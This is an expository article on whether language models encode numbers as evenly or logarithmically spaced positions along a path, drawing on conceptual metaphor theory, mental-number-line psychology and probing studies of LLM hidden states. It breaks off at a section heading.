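# How language models represent numbers and order, and whether they treat them as places on a path

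## The idea that numbers are places on a path, and how to test it in a language model

People often talk about numbers as though they were places. They count up to ten and back down, say that 98 is close to 100, and may teach 3 + 4 as starting at 3 and walking four steps away from zero to reach 7. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also produce 7 when someone types "3 + 4 =", and they learned to do so mainly from text. These models turn every piece of text into a long list of numbers that researchers can inspect and alter. Researchers can therefore test whether a model has something like a place for 3, a place for 7 and a way of getting from one to the other, or whether the walk is only a figure of speech.

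The path hypothesis is that a model encodes numbers, or other ordered items such as weekdays, as locations along a path and reasons by using those locations. A model could do the first without the second. For instance, it could encode 3 and 7 as positions on a line but add 3 and 4 by reproducing "3 + 4 = 7", a string that occurs many times in its training text.

### The path metaphor

The idea comes from conceptual metaphor theory, which the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson set out in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980). Lakoff (1999) said in an interview that he concluded in 1978 that metaphor was a basic mechanism of mind, not a minor device of poetry. The theory treats a metaphor as a mapping from one domain of experience, usually a concrete one, to a more abstract one. For example, English speakers talk of warming up to a colleague, getting an icy stare from a rival and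 breaking the ice with strangers. All three phrases rely on the same mapping, which treats affection as warmth.

Lakoff and Núñez (2000) apply the theory to mathematics in "A Brief Introduction to the Cognitive Science of the Embodied Mind", a chapter of their book *Where Mathematics Comes From*. They hold that the wording follows from the mapping. The mapping runs one way, from concrete to abstract, and inferences about the concrete carry over to the abstract. For example, someone deep inside a region is far from being out of it, so we infer that a person deep in a depression is far from being out of it too.

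Lakoff and Núñez describe a mental pattern for motion, the source-path-goal schema, which they find behind words such as *from*, *to* and *along*. It includes a moving thing, a starting point, an intended goal, a route, and the thing's position and direction at any moment. Several conclusions follow from the schema, and they become familiar facts about numbers when numbers replace the points. Someone who has followed a route to some point has been at every earlier point on it, just as a count from 3 to 7 goes through 5. Someone who travels from A to B and then from B to C has travelled from A to C, just as two additions in a row amount to one larger addition. If one traveller overtakes another on the way from A to B, the one in front is further from A and nearer to B, just as the number further along is the greater.

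The path schema is topological, meaning that a path can stretch, shrink or bend and still be a path. It therefore fixes the order of the places but not the distances between them. Arithmetic also needs the places to be evenly spaced, because walking four steps from 3 ends at 7 only if each place is one step from the next.

Lakoff and Núñez propose four "grounding" metaphors for arithmetic, each of which carries an everyday activity over to numbers. As Guhe, Pease and colleagues (2010), in *Mathematical reasoning with higher-order anti-unification*, list them, they are object collection, object construction, the measuring stick and motion along a path. Three plus four is then a pile of three things pushed together with a pile of four, or a thing of three parts that gains four more, or a three-unit length with a four-unit length laid against its end, or the walk. The mapping for the walk has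 these entries:

| Motion along a path | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| Acts of moving along the path | Operations |
| A point on the path | A number, or the result of an operation |
| The origin, where the path begins | Zero |
| A unit location, some point other than the origin | One |
| Further from the origin | Greater |
| Closer to the origin | Less |
| Moving some distance away from the origin | Addition |
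| Moving some distance toward the origin | Subtraction |

Thinking of numbers as places on a path supplies a zero that thinking of them as piles does not, because every path has a starting point but an empty pile is hardly a pile. Guhe and colleagues made this precise by writing each domain as a few logical axioms, which a matching procedure can compare for common patterns. Most of the path axioms have counterparts among the pile axioms, but one about the origin does not. It states that going back from a point by that point's own distance from the origin leads to the origin. In arithmetic this is *n* − *n* = 0, and carrying it over introduces zero into a system that had none. The procedure involves no physical movement, so at least this part of the metaphor does not require a body.

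### What critics said, and the replies

Linguists and psychologists have mostly doubted that the way people talk shows how they think. People can use a phrase without thinking of the comparison it came from, and those who say that a matter has "come to a head" are rarely thinking of a boil. Critics have also complained that researchers start from a few convenient examples, often invented, and then look for more like them. Steven Pinker, in *The Stuff of Thought* (2007), pointed out that people can criticise a metaphor and make jokes with it, which suggests that they can also think in some more abstract way.

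Defenders answer with evidence that does not come from vocabulary. Lakoff and Núñez cite psychological experiments and spontaneous gesture as well as language. Michael Ramscar and his co-authors found in three experiments that thinking about motion through a sequence of numbers or letters influenced how people then reasoned about time. For mathematics in particular, though, the evidence in 2000 was thin. Lakoff and Núñez admit that the study of mathematical ideas was too new for them to offer the range of evidence that others had gathered for everyday metaphor.

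Some of that evidence has appeared since, and not all of it fits well. Marghetis and colleagues (2014) point to influences in both directions, from number to spatial behaviour and from spatial attention to the numbers people produce, which is a little awkward for a mapping that is supposed to run one way. A study that Kiderra (2012) reported for the University of California, San Diego, suggests that people may also learn the number line from their culture, a conclusion Núñez himself defended.

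Mathematicians had other complaints. Bonnie Gold, who reviewed the book for the Mathematical Association of America, found the early metaphors rather sterile because they were "essentially isomorphisms", or exact structural matches between two systems. She also found plain errors in the book's treatment of infinity. One construction calls for a set of numbers that all lie strictly between 0 and 1/*n* but include an identity element for addition, which would have to be 0. Joseph Auslander, in American Scientist (2001), admired the philosophical chapters but listed further mistakes, including a circular proof in the treatment of Euler's equation. He also doubted that metaphor plays much of a role in advanced mathematics, where concepts, once developed, "acquire a life of their own".

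Lakoff and Núñez replied to Gold in a long comment beneath her MAA review. They blamed some errors on the publisher's editing and apologised for others as sloppy writing. They argued that the rest were not errors, because those passages were meant to describe how people conceive of limits and infinity, not to do mathematics. They conceded nothing about the isomorphisms, writing that a conceptual metaphor is a mechanism of the embodied human mind that has to explain observed data, whereas an isomorphism is a mathematical object that does not have to.

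The mistakes about infinity do little to weaken the account of 3 + 4, and Gold herself recommended the first half of the book. A less famous problem is that nothing about an ordinary path marks one of its points as "the unit location". A path is continuous, so it corresponds more naturally to the line of real numbers than to the sequence 1, 2, 3. The entry for "one" seems to have been added so that the path would produce arithmetic. A defender could say that footsteps supply the unit, but footsteps belong to the walker rather than the path, and they vary from one walker to another. Auslander's remark also applies to simpler mathematics than he discussed, since an adult who learned addition on a number line may now just remember that 3 + 4 is 7.

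The dispute over isomorphisms is useful for studying language models. A model that has only processed text has no body, so its numbers cannot be grounded in walking in the sense that Lakoff and Núñez intend. But researchers can still test the structural claim that Gold saw in the metaphor, which is that positions and moves inside the model might match numbers and operations, entry by entry.

### How a number reaches the model

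A language model receives text, not quantities. Before the model does anything, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, chunks that the model reads or writes as single units, and replaces each one with its index in a fixed vocabulary. Designers have chosen different ways of cutting up numbers:

| Scheme | 7 | 482 | 12345 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit at a time (Llama 2) | 7 | 4, 8, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
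| Up to three digits, grouped from the left (GPT-4, Llama 3) | 7 | 482 | 123, 45 |
| Up to three digits, grouped from the right | 7 | 482 | 12, 345 |

Some older tokenizers, including GPT-2's, had no special rule for digits. They merged strings that appeared often, so a frequently mentioned year could be one token while a rarer four-digit number was split into two.

These choices affect which representations researchers can find. If 482 is one token, the model can learn a stored entry for it, as it does for a common word. If 482 is split into three digits, the model has no such entry and has to assemble the value. Models of this kind process text from left to right, so at the token 4 the model has no access to the 8 and the 2 that follow, and the number could still be 4, 48 or 4 million. Researchers therefore have to look for the representation of 482 at the last digit or after it. Grouping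 digits from the left also makes a token's value depend on the length of the number, so the token 123 stands for 123 hundreds in 12345 and for 123 thousands in 123456.

Each token index selects a vector, a list of numbers, from a table that the model learned in training. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. The version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (the values that training sets) has 32 layers, and each vector has 4,096 entries. Every layer adds to the vector. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second step transforms the result. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for each entry in the vocabulary. For "3 + 4 =", the token 7 should have the highest probability.

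A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a model may have a place for 3 in this sense. Researchers can measure the distance between the hidden states for 3 and 7, or test whether the states for 1 to 100 lie along a line or a curve. Often only a subspace matters, meaning a small set of directions that carries one kind of information. The other directions carry the rest, such as that the token is a number, that it follows a plus sign, or that the sentence is in French.

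### Pictures, probes and patches

Researchers can't plot 4,096 dimensions directly, so many studies begin with principal component analysis. The researcher collects the hidden states for, say, the numbers 0 to 99 at one layer, subtracts their average, and finds the direction along which the points spread out most. This is the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. The researcher then plots the points on the first two or three components.

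Principal component analysis uses no information about which point belongs to which number, so if the points fall in numerical order, the researcher did not put the order there. But it finds the directions in which the points vary most, and these may not be the most important ones. The largest spread may separate one-digit from two-digit numbers, or common numbers from rare ones. Curves can also be misleading. If neighbouring items have similar vectors and similarity fades smoothly with distance in the sequence, the principal components tend to be wave-shaped, and plotting one against another produces an arch or a horseshoe even if the model does not use the curve.

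A probe is more direct. It is a simple function that a researcher trains to read a quantity off the hidden state. The commonest kind is linear,

estimate = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where *h* is the hidden state, *w* is a direction in the same space, *b* is a constant, and the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The researcher chooses *w* and *b* to fit the true values of some numbers and then tests the probe on numbers that it has not met. The second stage is essential. With 4,096 adjustable weights and a hundred examples, a probe can fit almost any labels, including random ones.

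Even if a probe works on new numbers, it shows only that the hidden state contains the information, not that the model uses it. Suppose a toy model stores a number's value in both the first and second entries of its hidden state, but later layers use only the second. A probe on the first entry would recover the value perfectly, yet changing that entry would not affect any answer. Real models may contain many such unused copies. A probe can also succeed by reading something that correlates with size, such as the number of digits or how often the number appears in text.

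To find out what information a model uses, researchers change its hidden states and check how its output changes. In patching, for example, they run the model on "3 + 4 =" and "5 + 4 =" and save the hidden state at the token 5 after some layer. They then run "3 + 4 =" again and replace the state at the 3 after that layer with the saved one. If the answer changes from 7 to 9, the replaced state carried the first operand to the rest of the computation.

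Swapping a whole hidden state shows where the information sits and not what form it takes, since a list of arbitrary codes would pass the same test. The path hypothesis needs a finer operation, in which the researcher replaces only the part along one direction. If *u* is a direction of length one, the edited state is

*h*′ = *h*₃ + (*u* · *h*₅ − *u* · *h*₃) *u*,

which gives the state for 3 the position of 5 along *u* and leaves everything else as it was. If the model now answers 9, position along *u* was enough. One can also skip the second run and push the state along *u* by a chosen amount, to see whether a push twice as long changes the answer by twice as much.

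Patching results can be misleading. If the model keeps a second copy of the number elsewhere, editing one copy may have no effect, even though the model normally uses both. An edit can also create a state that no real text would produce, and the answer then reflects how the model behaves when damaged. A patch along one direction sometimes works by activating a pathway that the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs. Results are more convincing when the edit is small, the prediction is exact and an equally large push in a random direction has no effect.

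### Four tests

The claim that a model treats numbers as places on a path can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is often poor evidence for another. Four tests distinguish these meanings.

1. Order: the positions recover the sequence. Reading along the line or curve gives 1, 2, 3 and so on, with nothing out of place.
2. Spacing: distances track differences. The gap between 3 and 7 should match the gap between 13 and 17, and it should be larger than the gap between 3 and 5.
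3. Motion: an operation shifts position along the path. Adding 4 should move the state by the same amount from any starting number.
4. Use: changing the position changes the answer as predicted. A state moved from the place of 3 to the place of 5 should yield 9 when the model adds 4.

A representation can pass the order test and fail all the others. Suppose that a model puts the numbers 1 to 5 along one direction at positions 0, 1, 10, 11 and 30. The numbers are in order, but the spacing is so uneven that 4 is closer to 1 than to 5. Adding 1 would require shifts of 1, 9, 1 and 19, so no single shift can represent "add 1". Suppose also that the model looks up sums in a memorised table, using another part of the hidden state that identifies the token. Then a researcher could move 2 to the position of 3, ask for 2 + 1, and still get 3. A plot that showed only the order of these positions would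 seem to support the path hypothesis.

The spacing test can also give an intermediate result, where numbers are in order but unevenly spaced. If positions follow the logarithm of the number, distances still grow with differences, but larger numbers are closer together. The distance from 3 to 7 is then ln(7/3), or about 0.85, while the distance from 30 to 34 is about 0.13. Such a line is good for comparing numbers, and multiplying by a given number always moves you the same distance along it. But adding 4 moves you a different distance depending on where you start, so four equal steps can't be relied on to add 4.

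Motion is the hardest of the four to establish, because the positions before and after an addition don't show how the model got from one to the other. If the places are evenly spaced and the model writes its answer on the same line, the answer to 3 + 4 will lie four units beyond 3 even if the model looked it up in a memorised table. A researcher therefore has to find the part of the computation that produces the shift and show that it depends on the 4 and not on the starting number, preferably using sums the model could not have memorised.

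The result may also differ between tasks. The same model might compare positions to decide which of two numbers is larger, but recall the answer when adding them. It would then pass the test of use for comparison and fail it for addition.

Order along one dimension is also not enough to make a representation spatial. Prices, ages and temperatures fall into a single order too, and anything a probe reads as one number will look like a line. The probe also cannot distinguish places on a path from lengths, since a place seven units from the origin and a length of seven units give the same reading. To call the arrangement spatial in a stronger sense, one would have to show that the model shares structure between numbers and actual places or distances. The four tests do not show this, because a model could pass them all even if its handling of numbers had nothing in common with its handling of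 streets and maps.

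## Evidence from people: the mental number line and its critics

In the 1960s, psychologists began testing whether people treat numbers as places on a path. They could not observe these places directly in the brain, so they timed simple judgements about numbers and asked what mental arrangement would make some judgements slower than others. Many settled on a mental number line, on which numbers are ordered by size and, for most readers of English or French, increase from left to right.

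### Comparing two digits

Moyer and Landauer (1967), in *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, asked how an educated adult decides which of two digits is larger. People might compare the digits as they compare two lengths, recall a stored answer for each pair, or calculate the answer, for instance by counting the steps from one digit to the other.

Moyer and Landauer showed people two digits side by side and timed how long they took to pick the larger. People answered faster when the digits were further apart, which psychologists call the distance effect. If people counted from one digit to the other, they would be slower on 2 and 8, which are six steps apart, than on 2 and 3. If they recalled the answer from a memorised table, there would be no obvious reason for either pair to be faster. People also do worse when the digits are larger. In an example from the Psychonomic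 Society's *More than a line*, they do worse on 7 and 9 than on 2 and 4, although both pairs differ by two.

Both patterns resemble Weber's law, which holds for brightness, loudness and many other physical quantities. Under this law, the smallest difference people can notice grows in proportion to the size of what they are judging. Someone who can just tell 10 dots from 12 without counting needs a difference of a fifth, so they can just tell 50 from 60 and 100 from 120. Babies show a similar limit. At six months they can tell 8 items from 16 but not 8 from 12, according to *Is There Really an Evolved Capacity for Number* (Núñez, 2017), a review of the evidence.

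A logarithmic line produces Weber's law if people misjudge positions by about the same amount everywhere along it. If the noticeable difference at *n* is *kn*, the distance between the two positions is

ln(*n* + *kn*) − ln(*n*) = ln(1 + *k*),

which does not depend on *n*. In the example *k* is 0.2, so 10 and 12, 50 and 60, and 100 and 120 are all about 0.18 apart, and all equally hard to separate. The digit pairs also fall into the right order. On this line 2 and 8 are 1.39 apart and 2 and 3 only 0.41, while 2 and 4 are 0.69 apart and 7 and 9 only 0.25.

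An evenly spaced line can produce the same judgements as a logarithmic one if the blur grows with the number, so that people misplace 10 by about 2 and 100 by about 20. Timing people's comparisons therefore won't easily show which account is right. Recordings from monkeys favour the logarithmic account. Individual neurons in the parietal and prefrontal cortex respond most strongly to a particular number of items, and their responses fall off symmetrically around that number on a logarithmic scale.

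People pick the smaller of 2 and 3 faster than the larger, but they pick the larger of 7 and 8 faster than the smaller. Neither version of the line can explain this by distance alone, because the distance is the same whichever question the experimenter asks. One alternative is that people first label digits as "small" or "large" and do more work only when both get the same label. Close digits would share a label more often, so this account also explains a distance effect without assuming a number line.

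### Small numbers on the left

The distance effect suggests that people represent number as a graded quantity, but a graded quantity need not be spatial. Nobody thinks of loudness as a place, for example. The best-known evidence linking numbers to space came from an experiment by Dehaene, Bossini and Giraux (1993) on how people judge whether a digit is odd or even. Dehaene (2025) describes the discovery as serendipitous in his lecture slides. Participants pressed one key for even digits and another for odd ones, and swapped the keys between blocks so that each hand gave each answer equally often. They responded faster to small numbers with the left-hand key and to large numbers with the right-hand key, although size was irrelevant to the task. The team called this the spatial-numerical association of response codes, or SNARC, effect.

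Whether a number counts as small depends on the other numbers in the experiment. People responded to 5 faster on the left when the digits ran from 4 to 9, and faster on the right when they ran from 0 to 5. If 5 had a fixed place to the left or right of the body, the faster side would not change. A mental line that people stretch or slide to fit the task could explain the change, but so could several mechanisms that don't involve a line.

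Colling, Szűcs and colleagues (2020), in *Registered Replication Report on Fischer, Castel, Dodd, and Pratt (2003)*, review these rival accounts. On one account, people in any two-choice task mark each item and each response as positive or negative, and answer faster when the marks match. "Large" and "right" would both be positive. This would explain why people also say "yes" faster to large numbers and "no" faster to small ones, even though neither spoken answer is on the left or right. On another account, the effect comes from order in short-term memory. Van Dijck and Fias (2011) had people memorise a list of fruit and vegetable names and then classify each name as a fruit or a vegetable. People responded faster with the left hand to names from early in the list, and faster with the right hand to names from late in the list. People have no lifelong order for fruit and vegetables, so at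 least some such mental lines must be temporary.

### The attention experiment that did not replicate

In 2003, Martin Fischer and three co-authors avoided the problem of left and right keys by giving participants a single button. A digit (1, 2, 8 or 9) appeared in the middle of a screen for 300 milliseconds. After a delay, a white circle appeared in a box on the left or the right, and participants pressed the button when they saw it. The digit did not predict the side. Since there was only one response, if people responded faster to circles on the left after a 1 or 2, the difference would have to arise before they chose a response, presumably because the digit had drawn their attention leftward.

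Fischer's team found such an advantage at most delays, and their paper was cited hundreds of times. Later attempts to reproduce the result were mixed, so Colling and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 17 laboratories, using a procedure that Fischer had vetted. The table shows how much faster people responded on average when the circle appeared on the side that matched the digit.

| Delay after the digit | Original (10 people) | Replication (1,105 people) |
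|---|---|---|
| 250 ms | −5.00 ms | −0.05 ms |
| 500 ms | 18.00 ms | 1.06 ms |
| 750 ms | 23.00 ms | 0.19 ms |
| 1,000 ms | 11.00 ms | 0.18 ms |

Across people and delays, the saving was positive exactly half the time, as expected by chance. The result at the 500-millisecond delay is statistically distinguishable from zero, so by a common definition it counts as a successful replication. Colling and colleagues reasonably reject that reading because a difference of one millisecond is too small for any plausible mechanism and far below the original 18 milliseconds. Finger-counting habits, handedness and skill at mathematics made no substantial difference to the results.

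This removes what had been strong evidence that merely seeing a number moves attention along a line. It does not undermine the key-press effect, and Colling and colleagues say explicitly that their results do not refute the mental number line. Most of their participants read only from left to right.

A published response, *What the Attentional-SNARC and its (null) replications can and cannot tell us*, argues that the failure to replicate challenges only the claim that the link between number and space is automatic. It doesn't give up that claim entirely, and it argues that other experiments support the link itself. In some of these, people have to process the digit and can't ignore it. In another, people see a 1 or a 9 and then judge which of two targets appeared first. *Is the attentional SNARC effect truly attentional* reports that an earlier positive result with this method did replicate.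 This gives the mental number line some support, though a person who has just seen a 1 might simply prefer to answer "left".

### Overshooting in addition and subtraction

The defenders also cite mental arithmetic, where addition biases people toward the right and subtraction toward the left. This evidence bears more directly on the path hypothesis than the digit experiments do, because it concerns an operation. If people add by moving along a line, they might also move too far.

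McCrink, Dehaene and Dehaene-Lambertz (2007) tested this with animations in which one group of dots joined another, or some dots left a group. Participants judged whether a proposed result was right, and they tended to accept results that were too large after addition and too small after subtraction. Psychologists call this pattern operational momentum, by analogy with the tendency to remember a moving object as having travelled further than it did.

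The name "operational momentum" assumes that movement causes the errors, but a compressed scale could produce them without any movement. Adding two logarithms multiplies the numbers they stand for, so someone who added the logarithmic positions of 3 and 4 without first undoing the compression would reach 12 instead of 7. Someone who subtracted 4 from 12 this way would reach 3 instead of 8. Partly undoing the compression would give smaller errors in the same directions. A rule of thumb such as "adding makes more" would also lead people to accept sums that are too large.

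### Asking people to place numbers on a line

A more direct method is to show people a line and ask where numbers go. When Western children place numbers on a line from 0 to 100, they at first spread out the small ones and may put 10 near the middle. By about second grade, they space numbers in this range evenly. These children have all seen rulers and page numbers, so in 2008 Dehaene, Izard and colleagues gave the task to the Mundurucú, an Amazonian people with few number words and little formal schooling (*Log or Linear*).

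Thirty-three adults and children each saw a line with one dot at the left end and ten at the right. After two practice trials with only 1 and 10, they pointed to where each new number belonged, whether it came as dots, a series of tones or a spoken word. On average, they placed the numbers in order but not evenly. They put 3 or 4 in the middle of the line, as on a logarithmic scale (√(1 × 10) is about 3.2), rather than the 5 or 6 expected from even spacing. American adults placed number words and small sets of dots evenly, but they also compressed the scale for tones and for sets of 10 to 100 dots, which are hard to count.

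The spacing could differ even within one person. The most educated Mundurucú placed Portuguese number words evenly and Mundurucú number words logarithmically. Dehaene and colleagues concluded that everyone shares the intuition that numbers map onto space, and that this mapping is logarithmic at first and becomes linear through culture. They suggest two sources for the change. One is measuring, which applies the same unit at different places and so would supply the fixed unit that an ordinary path lacks. The other is addition and subtraction, which teach that every number is one more than the last.

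One difficulty is that the experimenters provided the line. They also put the small number on the left, so the results don't show whether people naturally order numbers in a particular direction. People can place many graded things on a line when asked, including temperatures and the loudness of sounds. *Response to Comment on "Log or Linear?"* (Dehaene, Izard and colleagues, 2009) accepts that the task "may exemplify a general competence" for such analogies, but replies that participants chose number spontaneously when they could have used other features of the stimuli.

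### Is the line a cultural tool?

Rafael Núñez, Lakoff's co-author on the metaphors for arithmetic, raised a different objection. In *Number Concepts without Number Lines in an Indigenous Group*, Núñez, Cooperrider and Wassmann (2012) say that a number line must give each number its own place and that the distances between places must mean something. The second condition is close to the spacing test. They point out that counting on the body can fail this condition while keeping numbers roughly in order, because the gap between thumb and index finger is wider than the gap between index and middle finger, and 11 may be counted on a toe.

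Researchers gave the placement task to the Yupno of Papua New Guinea, who count using parts of the body and have number words beyond twenty but do not practise precise measurement. All 14 unschooled adults had shown they could pick out the right number of fruits for words from 1 to 10. Although the instructions described the line as a path from one end to the other, these adults put the numbers only at its two ends, as if sorting them into small and large. Six Yupno with more schooling used the whole line, though less evenly than a comparison group in California.

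Núñez and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Mundurucú data, where 13 of 35 runs used mainly the endpoints. Dehaene's team had mentioned these participants and checked that they did not account for the compressed average. So the objection barely affects the finding of compression, but it weakens the claim that everyone maps numbers onto a line without being taught. A sample of 14 is small, and a person whose only practice trials are at the two ends might think the task is sorting. But if the intuition is universal, it should appear even then.

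The direction of the effect depends more clearly on culture. In the 1993 experiments, the left-right effect weakened or reversed in Iranian participants, who had learned to read from right to left. Zebian (2005) found it reversed in people who read only Arabic, weaker in people who read both Arabic and English, and absent in Arabic speakers who could not read. Instructions can also change the direction. When Bächtold and colleagues (1998) told people to picture a clock face, where 1 to 5 are on the right, they associated small numbers with the right.

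Núñez (2017) argues that evolution gave humans and other animals rough abilities to compare quantities, and that exact numbers came from culture. He compares the claim that we evolved a capacity for number to a claim that we evolved to snowboard, which requires balance, an ability that did not evolve for snowboarding. He also faults himself and Lakoff for titling a chapter "The brain's innate arithmetic". Historical evidence is harder to use. The Aperiodical's *The number line is not an intuitive concept* (2012) relays a remark in the Yupno paper that no drawings of number lines seem to predate the 17th century. But the nilometer, a marked gauge for the height of the Nile, is very nearly a number line, and Dehaene counts it among the first numerical displays.

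Both sides attribute the evenly spaced number line, on which four steps always add 4, to culture. They disagree about whether a compressed line comes before schooling.

### Which of these effects could appear in a language model?

A model that answers in one token uses the same number of layers to compare 2 with 3 as to compare 2 with 8, so researchers can't look for a distance effect in reaction times. They can look for one in its errors or in the probability it gives the right answer. They can also measure the spacing between numbers directly in the hidden states, while psychologists could only infer it from where people pointed. If a model's wrong sums are usually too large and its wrong differences too small, the pattern would resemble operational momentum, with the same doubt about whether movement causes it. Researchers could also test whether the position of 5 shifts when the other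 numbers in the prompt range from 4 to 9 instead of from 0 to 5.

The left-right effects have no such counterpart in language models. A magnitude axis, a direction in the hidden states along which numbers are arranged by size, has no left or right end, and a researcher can reverse it without changing anything the model does. In people, the effects involve the hands, the eyes and the surrounding space. *Moving the eyes along the mental number line* (Schwarz and Keus, 2004) compared eye-movement responses with hand responses, and *Numbers within Our Hands* reports changes in the excitability of right-hand muscles while people judged digits as odd or even. *The Universal SNARC Effect* argues that the association does not depend on vision, but people who only hear the numbers still have a left and a right hand to answer with. A researcher could ask a language model to answer "left" or "right",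 but a preference for "left" after small numbers might only reflect how often those words occur together in text.

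## Magnitude as position on a line: even or compressed spacing

Several teams have found a magnitude axis in the hidden states of language models, meaning a direction that arranges numbers by size, but they describe its spacing differently. The numbers might be evenly spaced, as on a ruler, or they might get closer together as they grow, as they did when the Mundurucú placed dots on a line.

### Reading a number's size

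Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, looked for the axis with linear probes. They wrote 9,000 addition questions, 1,000 for each number length from 2 to 10 digits, and gave them to Llama 2 (7B and 13B) and Mistral-7B. They trained a probe to predict log₂ *x* from the hidden state at the last digit of each number *x*.

On questions not used to train the probes, the readings correlated strongly with the true values at every layer. More complex probes, which could also have decoded a curved representation, did no better. But at every layer, fewer than half of the readings came within 1% of the true number.

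A probe could also achieve a strong correlation here from digit count alone. The numbers run from 10 to almost ten billion, so their length would explain about 99% of the variance in log₂ *x*. The first-layer probes came close to using only length, giving similar predictions for all numbers with the same number of digits. To test whether length explained the results, Zhu and colleagues trained probes to predict a random number with as many digits as the real one. Those probes did worse, so the hidden states must contain information beyond length.

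"Linearly" in the paper's title means that a linear function can read the quantity, not that the numbers are evenly spaced. The quantity was the logarithm of the number, which the team chose because the raw values vary too widely for a stable fit. If such a probe were perfect, 10 and 20 would be as far apart along its direction as 100 and 200, so the line would be compressed.

A probe is a poor way to measure spacing because the result can depend on which target the researcher trains it to predict. Suppose one entry of a hidden state holds *n* and another holds log *n*. A probe trained on values would give an evenly spaced line, one trained on logarithms would give a compressed line, and both would be correct.

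### Two formulas for distance

An alternative is to measure the distance *d* between the hidden states for two numbers, *m* and *n*, and ask which formula predicts it better:

even spacing: *d* = *a* + *b*|*m* − *n*|

logarithmic spacing: *d* = *a* + *b*|log *m* − log *n*|

The researcher fits the constants *a* and *b* to the data, using the same values for all pairs. The formulas differ in which pairs should be equally far apart. The table gives the term that *b* multiplies, using natural logarithms.

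| Pair | Even spacing | Logarithmic spacing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 10 and 11 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 and 20 | 10 | 0.69 |
| 100 and 110 | 10 | 0.10 |

On an evenly spaced number line, 1 and 2 are as far apart as 10 and 11, while on a logarithmic one they are as far apart as 10 and 20.

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) studied number spacing in six models, including GPT-2 Large, Mistral-7B and three versions of Llama. They used the numbers from 1 to 20 and groups of forty numbers around 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten. Each model was prompted with a few examples and then a number to copy, and the team recorded the hidden state just before the copy. They then applied principal component analysis, which doesn't use the numbers' values, and kept the first component. In five models, the numbers were in nearly the right order along this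 component, with rank correlations of .93 to .97 (1 is perfect). In Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, the correlation was only .41.

To measure the spacing, they estimated the ratio of each gap between neighbouring groups to the one before it. The ratio would be 10 on an evenly spaced line, since 1,000 to 10,000 is ten times as far as 100 to 1,000, and 1 on a logarithmic line, where the gaps are equal. The six models had ratios between 0.54 and 1.33, so all six lines were heavily compressed, three of them more than a logarithmic line.

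The team also tried partial least squares, which looks for the directions in the hidden states that vary most closely with a target. With the raw values as the target, the ratios rose to between 1.15 and 4.65 in five models and to about 15, with a large uncertainty, in Mistral. AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that only principal components reveal systematic compression, because the target distorts the spacing. They seem right about the distortion, but they understate their result. Even spacing would give a ratio of 10, so five of the six lines were still compressed even though the method was pulling them towards even spacing.

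Larger numbers take up more tokens, so as a control the team repeated the analysis with random strings of letters of matching lengths. The first component explained 16% to 24% of the variance for letters, compared with 31% to 60% for numbers. In Mistral and Pythia, however, it ordered the letter strings almost as well as the numbers, with rank correlations of .89. Part of what looks like a number line in these two models may therefore just reflect length.

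### A preregistered test

The most thorough comparison of the two formulas is Jon-Paul Cacioli's *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026). Cacioli, an independent researcher, registered his hypotheses, analyses and criteria for success before collecting data, so he could not choose the formula after seeing the distances. He mainly tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral-7B.

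Cacioli used 26 numbers: 1 to 10, then 15, then the tens from 20 to 100, then 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000. Each number appeared in five sentences, such as "The number 20 is a quantity". He averaged each number's hidden states over its five sentences, then measured the distances between all 325 pairs, once by the angle between the vectors and once by the straight-line distance.

The logarithmic formula fitted the distances best in all 16 of the later layers, in both models and on both measures of distance. In the layers of Llama where the pattern was clearest, it explained 83% to 88% of the variance in the distances, while even spacing explained 14% to 32%. Cacioli also fitted a more flexible formula, in which distance depends on |*m*^β − *n*^β|. A β of 1 gives even spacing and a β close to 0 gives logarithmic spacing. The best-fitting β was about 0.01. The logarithmic formula also fitted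 best in Qwen 2.5, a third model he added after registering the study, but less decisively, explaining up to about 54% of the variance in most of the layers he examined.

He found the same preference for durations from a second to a year and for distances from a metre to 1,000 kilometres, though the flexible formula sometimes did better for durations. Number length had a smaller effect, accounting for 8% to 15% of the variance in the distances between numbers, compared with 55% to 63% for the logarithm of their size.

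Cacioli's results agree with those of Zhu and colleagues better than he suggests. He describes their probes as favouring a linear target over a logarithmic one, but all of them predicted logarithms. To reconcile the two studies, he proposes that the line is logarithmic as a whole but nearly straight over short stretches. On a logarithmic line, the step from 100 to 101 is 0.0100 and the step from 109 to 110 is 0.0091, so the curvature would hardly affect a linear probe in that range. This is true of logarithms, but it isn't needed to explain what Zhu and colleagues found.

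Cacioli explains the compression with efficient coding, a theory from neuroscience on which a system with limited capacity gives the most room to the inputs it meets most often. If the number *n* appears with a frequency proportional to 1/*n*, and equal lengths of the line serve equal shares of those appearances, then the position of *n* is the integral of 1/*s* from 1 to *n*, which is log *n*. Cacioli counted six million occurrences of whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 in a large collection of web pages and found that frequency fell as *n*^−0.77, which he regards as close enough to 1/*n* for the theory to predict roughly logarithmic spacing.

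It is close, but the same calculation with 0.77 puts *n* at a position proportional to *n*^0.23. On that line, the step from 500 to 1,000 would be about four times as long as the step from 1 to 2. On a logarithmic line the two steps are equal, and Cacioli's models are very close to logarithmic. So word frequencies might explain why the line is compressed, but not by how much. Cacioli acknowledges that his evidence is correlational. To show a cause, someone would have to train models on text in which numbers had different frequencies.

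The study also uses only models that are small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It tests just 26 numbers, most of them round, which are few points for inferring the shape of a line. Its single author planned to test number words such as "forty-seven" but didn't, so the results don't show whether the models put the word and the digits in the same place. Only one of his three main predictions, the one about geometry, held in both models.

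### Value, logarithm and rank

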